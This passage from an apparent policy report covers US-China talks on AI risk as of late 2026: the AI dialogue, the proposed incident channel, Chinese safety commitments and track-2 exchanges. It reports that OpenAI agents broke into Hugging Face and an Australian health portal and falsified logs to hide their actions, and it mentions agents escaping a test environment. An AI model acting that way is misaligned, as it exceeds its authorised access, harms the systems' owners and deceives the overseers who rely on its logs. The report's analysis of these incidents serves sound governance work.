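Some American policymakers expect talks mainly to buy time for Beijing. As Kimmel describes their view, Chinese negotiators have an incentive to concede very little, and drawn-out talks delay changes to a status quo that China often wants to keep. For example, American officials might postpone a new chip restriction to avoid spoiling a coming meeting. Chinese companies would use the delay to catch up, and the meeting might produce only a joint statement. Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, since a meeting on AI makes them look responsible and gives them something to announce after an otherwise difficult summit.

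The stalling argument works only if Washington holds back while it talks. It didn't in at least one important case in 2026. The Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres in November, two months after the governments had agreed on their AI dialogue. Officials may still have quietly delayed other measures. Kimmel proposes leaving export controls to the economic talks that already deal with them, which would make it harder for either side to trade safety cooperation for chips.

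Another objection is that the two governments may agree on words but mean different things by them. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI and the prevention of "malicious use". An American safety researcher would probably take this to mean models that obey their operators and refuse to help terrorists. Kimmel warns that such terms can also refer to protecting a country's own technology industry and national security against foreign threats, as they have in cybersecurity. A government could then replace American software with its own and claim to be keeping a promise of "controllable" AI.

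Both meanings can appear in a single Chinese document. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the security requirements for generative AI written by TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 treats content that violates "core Socialist values" as a main security risk, and it tells providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row. It also tells providers to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, abilities that worry American researchers too.

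Negotiators can avoid much of the confusion by naming a specific ability and agreeing on a test for it. For example, testers in both countries can check whether a model can copy itself to another server, even if the two governments never agree on what "safe AI" means.

### The 2015 accord on cyber theft

Sceptics can also point to the agreement the US and China made when Xi visited the United States in 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the accord short-lived and unenforceable.

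The accord's wording helps to explain why. Suppose an American manufacturer finds that someone has copied its turbine designs. To prove a breach of the accord, investigators would have to trace the intrusion to China, then show that the government carried it out or knowingly supported it and that the purpose was commercial. Beijing could reply that criminals were responsible, or that its spies had wanted military information, which the accord didn't cover. As Kimmel points out, neither side trusts the other to judge its intent.

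An AI agreement that depended on intent would have the same weakness. A promise not to develop AI for hostile purposes, for instance, would be almost impossible to enforce. Promises about visible acts, such as publishing the results of a safety test before releasing a model, would be easier to check. Some useful exchanges don't require a promise. If American officials explain how a group of AI agents escaped from a test environment, Chinese laboratories can fix the same flaw in their own, even if their government has signed nothing.

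This reply works best for modest agreements. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a test report, but it is much harder to see whether a laboratory is secretly training a dangerous model. The accord is therefore a good argument against relying on a general promise of restraint, but a weaker one against exchanging information or agreeing on tests.

Official talks can also collapse for reasons unrelated to their subject. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. An AI dialogue could end the same way, even if the technical discussions were going well. Singer (2026) accepts that there will never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but considers 2026 much better than 2024.

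### Ways that engagement could do harm

80,000 Hours warns that people in this field can make things worse. Someone who acts alone, for instance by publishing a Chinese official's private remark, could damage contacts that others have spent years building. Someone who helps the two sides reach a compromise might also make harmful uses of AI easier.

The work can harm the careers of the people who do it. Spending a long time in China, or keeping in close contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder for an American to get a security clearance. If so, the US government would struggle to hire the people who know its Chinese counterparts best. Think tanks also risk sanctions. In March 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials.

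Founders Pledge worries that participants in the meetings may lie or spy for their governments, and that a government may arrest a visitor on false charges. It says organisers can reduce these risks by meeting in a third country, briefing participants on what they can safely share, asking for evidence of any claim about capabilities, and comparing that claim with other sources. These precautions seem sensible, although a briefing on espionage may make experts speak less frankly.

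Founders Pledge also considers whether a slower race would delay technologies that make war less destructive, such as better defences against attack. Based on long-term trends and expert opinion, it judges that competition is more likely to make future wars worse and accidents more common. This may not hold for every technology. Software that finds and repairs security flaws, for example, could make both countries safer if it arrived sooner.

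### An American lead as the alternative

Many sceptics would rather rely on the United States staying ahead. Transformer reports that the day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture-capital firm that opposed California's safety bill, has argued that the greatest risk from AI is that China uses it to dominate the world.

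This approach is appealing because it doesn't depend on trust. The United States can fund research, guard its models against theft and restrict chip exports without verifying what China says about its own laboratories, and it would keep its lead even if talks collapsed.

But a lead protects against only some of the dangers. It makes the Chinese government less likely to have the most powerful AI first. It doesn't prevent an accident at an American laboratory, stop a criminal from using an open-weight model already on his computer, or keep a less advanced Chinese model under control.

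A lead over China also helps safety only if American companies use the extra time for safety work, and Asialink notes that many of them are competing with one another. The government could require every company to run more tests, but Andreessen made his argument about China in an essay opposing safety regulation. Anyone who defends the lead as a source of safety needs to explain who will make the companies use the time that way.

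Astral Codex Ten, which expects light safety rules to use up little of the US lead, estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test published models. It put their combined budgets at $20 million a year and assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work, or 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told the blog that delays and added complexity would matter more than the direct expense, and suggested a figure of 1% instead.

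The US can also negotiate with China while trying to stay ahead. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that both countries have logical economic and geopolitical reasons to compete, but urge Trump to make an "AI deal" with China because unchecked escalation by either side could undermine global security. In the race model, too, a longer lead helps more when enmity is low. The two approaches conflict mainly when China asks for concessions that would shorten the US lead, such as access to advanced chips, or when a measure to protect the lead makes China less willing to talk.

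### Whether Beijing shares the concern

Engagement is unlikely to reduce catastrophic risk if China's leaders don't believe in that risk, or don't care enough to give anything up to reduce it. Their public statements suggest they take it at least somewhat seriously. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should establish systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also point to the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, though companies don't have to follow it.

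Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries worried about AI that improves itself rapidly or escapes human control. But they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and didn't try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. Their collection shows that some influential Chinese scientists share the concern, but not how common it is.

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Leading Chinese AI institutions launched it in February 2025, during an international summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only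 winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Singer and colleagues think these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but suspect the government backs the association mainly to have a part in international discussions. When they wrote, the association represented China abroad and advised the government but, unlike the American and British institutes, didn't test models itself. Some of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although the quality of their tests was sometimes unclear.

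The record of Chinese companies is weaker. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies promised to publish frameworks saying which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Three of the companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, were Chinese. None of the three had published a framework by November 2025, and Zhang and colleagues still reported none in their June 2026 paper. Five of the other 17 signatories had not published one either.

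Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the Beijing research group Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Some companies may do more than they disclose. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't released the results. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good or led DeepSeek to change anything.

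Chinese companies have been more willing to make promises at home. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association convened a session at which companies updated the commitments to cover misuse in "frontier fields", and five more signed. That same month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release.

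Interest has continued to grow since then. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. This figure measures researchers' work, which may differ from what companies do or what the government would accept.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is closer to industry. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who worries about a self-fulfilling race, led the work. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the document recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance, test for dangerous capabilities before deployment,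 and keep the option of shutting a system down. The Seoul signatories promised much the same measures. MiniMax has now contributed to a document that recommends them, though this doesn't commit the company to anything. The document treats crime, disinformation and failures of critical systems as more pressing than catastrophic risks, whose triggers it considers poorly understood.

China's binding rules show the government's own priorities. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI have had to register many of their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers political content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues say that China's rules deal mainly with such harms rather than catastrophic ones. But the government can act quickly when it sees a threat to itself. In early 2026, after Chinese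 companies and local governments rapidly adopted an AI agent called OpenClaw, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of fears about data security.

This is good evidence that Chinese scientists and regulators care about catastrophic risk, but much weaker evidence that the leadership would slow AI development to reduce it. A government can fear AI accidents and still reject a slowdown that would leave it in second place. Kimmel doubts that China would accept the openness and restraint that arms control depends on. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. Chinese officials also have to consider whether American safety proposals are attempts to hold China back.

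### The same test for Washington

American statements have been less consistent than Chinese ones. China-US Focus reports that after the summit in May 2026, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. In September he rejected calls to slow down, but that month his government agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. His administration has kept the American safety institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety could make it hard for the Chinese association to work with its American counterpart.

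The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires companies to report some incidents within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's takes effect a year later. On paper, these laws deal with catastrophic risk more directly than China's binding rules do, but China's rules apply nationwide and require an assessment before release.

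American companies have disclosed more than Chinese ones, but they can change their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Each country gives the same reason for not slowing down alone. American sceptics could treat the missing Chinese frameworks as proof that Chinese companies aren't serious, while Chinese sceptics could point to Anthropic's decision and to the American government tightening its chip rules two months after agreeing to talk about safety.

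Neither country legally limits how capable a model its companies may build. An American negotiator who proposed such a limit would be asking China to accept a restriction that the United States hasn't imposed on its own companies, and a Chinese negotiator would face the same problem.

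## Government talks and the AI incident channel

Official US-China talks remain far from an agreement to limit how capable AI models may be. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI, and promised each other a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States also says the two presidents agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government has published a text.

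### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It produced no joint statement, common project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In separate summaries, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

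Each side also raised a complaint that the other could not settle at the meeting. The Americans brought up the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation, and the Chinese objected to US export controls on AI chips. China's Foreign Ministry saw the meeting mainly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China also wanted the United Nations to be central to any global rules, which the United States did not endorse.

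The two governments later agreed to a second round of talks, but the Biden administration ended before it took place. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue, and most of the two countries' dealings on AI concerned chips. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes two years without formal government talks on AI risks, although private experts from both countries kept meeting.

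In November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". The leaders of the two countries had never before formally said that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with this statement, but Kimmel also mentions a working group on nuclear command and control from the same year, so it is hard to say how much the talks contributed.

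The sentence covers only the decision to use a weapon, not software that scans radar data for incoming missiles or ranks options for a commander. An error in either could lead a human to make the wrong decision. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to work out more detailed red lines. The sentence also doesn't give either country a way to check on the other. It was easy to agree to because neither government was likely to want a machine to launch its missiles, and this may be why the two could agree on it when they could agree on nothing else.

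### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but "a little hard" to agree on between competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (groups such as terrorists and criminals). He also described a sudden jump in capability with Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, and predicted similar jumps at OpenAI and Google.

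Bessent's stated aim was narrow, because a protocol about non-state actors would not cover an accident at an American or Chinese laboratory. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something broader before the summit when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

The talks also started late. Bessent had expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. On 7 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about rumours of a dialogue in the coming weeks, and the spokesperson replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, as Shao and Feng (2026) report in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*. The dialogue took place in the United States shortly before Xi's visit there later that month, about eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit.

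The dialogue took place inside the trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The agenda had therefore widened since May to include accidents. The attacks by OpenAI's agents on outside companies in July probably help explain the change.

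Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what it had agreed. The table compares the White House's wording, quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the wording in *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
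| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The two texts match closely except for the name. The White House says both sides agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but Xinhua doesn't use it. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any person, which don't exist yet. If an official read "SI incidents" in that sense, almost nothing would qualify. The White House seems to mean AI in general, so the two sides probably differ only in wording, but an emergency line would work better if both governments used the same term for what it covers.

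Both texts omit most of the details needed to make the channel work. According to Arab48, the White House document specifies no agency to run it, no procedure and no types of incident that would call for its use. The document also sets no start date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments separately agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

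Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He says China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

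China's view of the talks had changed little since Geneva. Three days after the summit, the Foreign Ministry called the dialogue "integral to" a stable relationship between the two countries and said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen and military decisions

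Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on United States-China Relations. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Neither subject appears in the September announcements. Bessent also said superintelligence would be a focus of US talks with China at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

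Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese summary reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

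No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. The Chinese embassy in Washington used the same general wording, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*.

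The two accounts are compatible. "Human control" of all AI would include military AI, and Xi may well have said something that Bessent could fairly describe as a military commitment. But only the US government has described such a commitment, and it did so in a television interview. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but the White House announced it in formal language on behalf of both sides.

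Bessent's own wording also varied, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". The difference could affect a warship's air defences, which shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about any military decision would forbid this, while a rule about major actions would probably allow it. Centrum.cz raises the related question of whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or someone would have to confirm every strike. If approving the whole operation is enough, a general could authorise an attack in the morning and leave software to choose the targets all day. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

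Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He says that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on AI's recommendations. A human would still be involved in every decision, as Bessent's version requires, but might contribute very little.

### The exchange due in November

In their September texts, Beijing and Washington both promised another meeting on AI, which Beijing said would be held in November and Washington said would be held by November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as November 27 and reported that teams from both sides were settling the agenda and the list of participants. As of early December, there appear to be no public reports that the meeting took place.

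The governments may have met without announcing it. They may also count their discussions at the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since the experts who spoke to VOA had expected the next round around or during the summit. However, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the presidents met, still describes the next dialogue as set for November. Or the meeting may have been delayed, as the first one was over the summer.

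The November AI meeting was somewhat more likely delayed than held in secret, because China has quickly publicized other meetings with the US. Its Commerce Ministry announced the September AI dialogue within days. When officials from both countries held farm trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the ministry reported on them the day after they ended, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The ministry might treat AI differently because it is a more sensitive subject than farm trade. If the AI meeting was delayed, the governments lost their first scheduled chance to decide how the incident channel would work.

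### Who runs the talks

The agencies in charge have changed since 2024. In Geneva that year, the National Security Council and the State Department led the US side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. In September 2026, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, also chaired the AI dialogue, according to UDN.

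The Foreign Ministry announced the new dialogue in May. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a reporter asked the ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the "competent authorities" but didn't say which ones.

No single agency is responsible for AI because it affects the work of so many. An agreement on testing models would concern the bodies that regulate AI companies. A warning about a cyberattack would involve the intelligence services, and the armed forces would have to carry out a rule about military decisions. In Washington the Treasury leads the talks with China, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Bessent has publicly described differences between the two departments over those rules. A Chinese negotiator therefore can't get a complete answer from their American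 counterpart about what the United States will do next on AI.

Attaching AI to the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He meet regularly, have direct access to their presidents, and have kept talking through several disputes. A separate AI dialogue between more junior officials might lapse after one meeting, as the Geneva dialogue did.

The two governments have put safety and export controls under the same pair of officials, rather than separating them as Kimmel proposed. The disadvantage is that a trade crisis could interrupt the safety talks, though the officials could still keep the two subjects apart on the agenda.

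The incident channel also needs people who can answer it at any hour. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would probably require dedicated technical staff, who could work within the existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. A treasury secretary can negotiate such a channel, but technical staff would have to read the server logs.

### How a warning would travel

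Suppose an AI agent from one country causes trouble in the other. For the channel to help, five things have to happen:

1. Someone detects the incident.
2. The company that runs the agent learns that it is responsible and tells its own government.
3. The government decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. It tells the other capital.
5. The other capital answers.

For the second step, Triolo says that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's 24-hour reporting rule is a state law with a narrow scope. Under an accord with the White House, American companies have also promised that by 31 December 2026 they will appoint an internal team and an outside auditor, and announce how they will stop models from gaining unexpected access to other people's systems, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene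 pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These measures could help a company notice an incident sooner, but Mediafax lists no commitment to report incidents to the government.

This step can fail completely with open-weight models. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and runs agents on rented servers, the developer has no records to check and may learn of an attack from the news. The Chinese government could then truthfully say that it didn't know about the attack.

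The governments would also have to agree on a threshold, and the experts who spoke to VOA suggested different ones. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She adds that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

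A low reporting threshold would produce many notices, each an admission that a company had broken into somebody's computers. Officials might begin to ignore them, and companies would have a reason not to report incidents. With a high threshold, the governments would rarely use the channel and might have no practice with it when a real crisis came.

### The Hugging Face attack with a Chinese victim

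The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents shows how these steps could work in practice. Nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, so such an incident has already affected a foreign government.

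The right-hand column is a hypothetical in which the agents broke into a similar site in China, the incident channel already existed, and everything else happened on the same dates. The actual dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and the press coverage of it.

| July 2026 | What happened | What the two governments would have known |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents carried out the attack | Perhaps nothing |
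| 16 | The victim disclosed it | Beijing would know of an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | Washington would know too, if OpenAI told it |

**Detection.** The victim knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that it was the attacker. Beijing would therefore have had a reason to use the channel before Washington did, and would have been asking about the attack instead of receiving a warning. Its investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders and forged logs, which would have looked more like the work of a foreign intelligence service than of a company testing its software.

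**Reporting.** Between 16 and 20 July, the United States could honestly have said only that it didn't know who was responsible. It could have asked its intelligence agencies whether they had done it, but Beijing would have given a denial from them little weight. A question from Beijing might still have helped OpenAI find the cause a few days sooner, if US officials had passed it on to American AI companies and asked them to check their own systems. This would have required someone in Washington with contacts at each company and the authority to insist on an answer.

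Under Triolo's test, the attack would clearly qualify, because agents had entered a Chinese company's systems without permission. Under Chan's, it probably wouldn't, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage seems to have been limited. It would fall into Sisson's category of research accidents, but the category alone doesn't determine how serious an accident has to be to qualify. Without an agreed threshold, American officials would have had to decide for themselves whether to admit to Beijing that an American company had hacked a Chinese one, and they would have had an obvious reason to wait.

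By 20 July a bare admission might not have satisfied Beijing, which would have wanted evidence that the attack was an accident. The best evidence would be the agents' records of their instructions and actions. But those records could also show Chinese intelligence and OpenAI's competitors how the agents escaped and which security flaws they used. China would have secrets to protect too, because describing the intrusion in detail would reveal what its investigators can and can't detect. If the victim had been a military laboratory, Beijing might have refused to admit that anything had happened. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how it protects sensitive information.

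A short first message could avoid much of this problem. It might give the time of the attack, the internet addresses the agents used and a statement that no government agency was involved. The Chinese site could use the addresses to block any agents still active, even if Beijing didn't believe the rest.

The two countries already have a telephone line for crises, but a call on it has gone unanswered. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and the American military shot it down as a spy craft. Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defence, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the line, called the Defense Telephone Link, but China's military didn't connect the call. Kimmel warns that a hotline could go unused in the same way during a politically sensitive AI incident.

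Part of the difficulty may be that a Chinese officer needs an approved position before taking such a call, and in a crisis the leadership may not have one yet. If so, faster technology would not help. A line between technical staff might work better than one between ministers, because a technician can acknowledge a list of internet addresses without taking a position on who is to blame.

An unanswered warning can still do some good if the other side reads it, but a question does no good without an answer, and a reassurance does no good if the other side refuses to hear it. In the July case, Beijing would have begun with a question that Washington couldn't have answered for four days. The channel would probably have shortened the period of suspicion but not eliminated it. That could be enough in a quiet month, but four days without an answer would be much more dangerous if the same attack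 came during a confrontation over Taiwan.

### The chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued its rule to stop Chinese developers from renting large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would have come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which cites these figures, says that both sources are now under scrutiny. How much computing power China loses will depend on enforcement.

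American officials regard the rule as compatible with talks on safety. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that competition had "nothing to do" with the understanding on military decisions. Official commentators in China see a contradiction. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published four days before the rule, accused the United States of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. After the rule came out, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened unspecified countermeasures.

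The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead anyway, and Xi repeated his call to cooperate on the risks of AI. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient because different American agencies have "different practices". The division between the US Treasury and Commerce departments may have helped the talks survive, because Chinese officials could blame one department while dealing with the other.

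This is some evidence that the two countries can disagree about chips and still talk about safety, but Xi had other reasons for restraint. He wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times, and he appears to be relying on his rapport with Trump. Zhou also said China might still act later. Postponing a meeting on AI would be an easy way for China to show displeasure without hurting its exporters. There is no public evidence that this happened to the November exchange, but farm talks went ahead in the same week.

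A breakdown in the trade talks would be a bigger test for the AI dialogue. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and by early December the two governments were already accusing each other of mistreating foreign companies, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The AI dialogue is currently part of the trade negotiations, so if they fail to extend the truce, it will have to continue separately or stop.

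## Unofficial dialogues and scientific exchanges

If the end of the trade truce stops the official AI talks, private experts will probably keep meeting, as they did during the two-year gap in official talks after Geneva. Retired officers, former officials and scientists from both countries have discussed AI in private since about 2018. Their meetings have produced glossaries, joint statements and lists of research priorities. It is much harder to show that they have changed what either government does.

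### How a private talk is meant to reach a government

In each country, a convener, usually a think tank or university, chooses the delegation to a dialogue. The ideal member understands the technology and can also get a meeting with an official. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, has led the American side of the dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a series of talks that met in Thailand in May 2024. He and an anonymous former official described the talks in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

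The discussions are off the record. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about theirs for the first few years, and Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, thinks this made it easier to build trust. He and other members explained their methods in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a recorded discussion. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on topics such as how AI systems fail. Meserole considers the memos on failures among the most useful things the teams did, because ignorance can encourage a race. If American officers think their Chinese counterparts don't understand how AI fails, they will expect China to field unsafe systems quickly, and may cut back on their own testing to keep up. A memo showing that the other side understands the dangers weakens the case for doing so.

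The teams also play war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, writes scenarios in which nobody can tell which country is which, and sometimes puts Americans and Chinese on the same team. The Thailand group used a similar exercise, in which a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" and Green-Land says an algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe this, so they began to draft standards for testing weapons before use. They also began to draft standards for investigating accidents, because neither country would let the other run the investigation.

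Participants then take what they have learned to officials. Shanahan's team met Pentagon staff before the Thailand talks and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous official also described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". The official assumed somebody at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get the American message to Beijing faster.

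Officials have reasons to listen to people who take part in unofficial dialogues. David Edelman, a former US official who now takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government lack the time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". A private group can do that work, and the government can disown the result if it turns out badly.

The process can fail at several points. Participants may agree only on principles so general that no official needs them. Their contacts may leave office after an election. Even an official who likes an idea may have no use for it until the two governments are talking.

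### What Concordia AI counts

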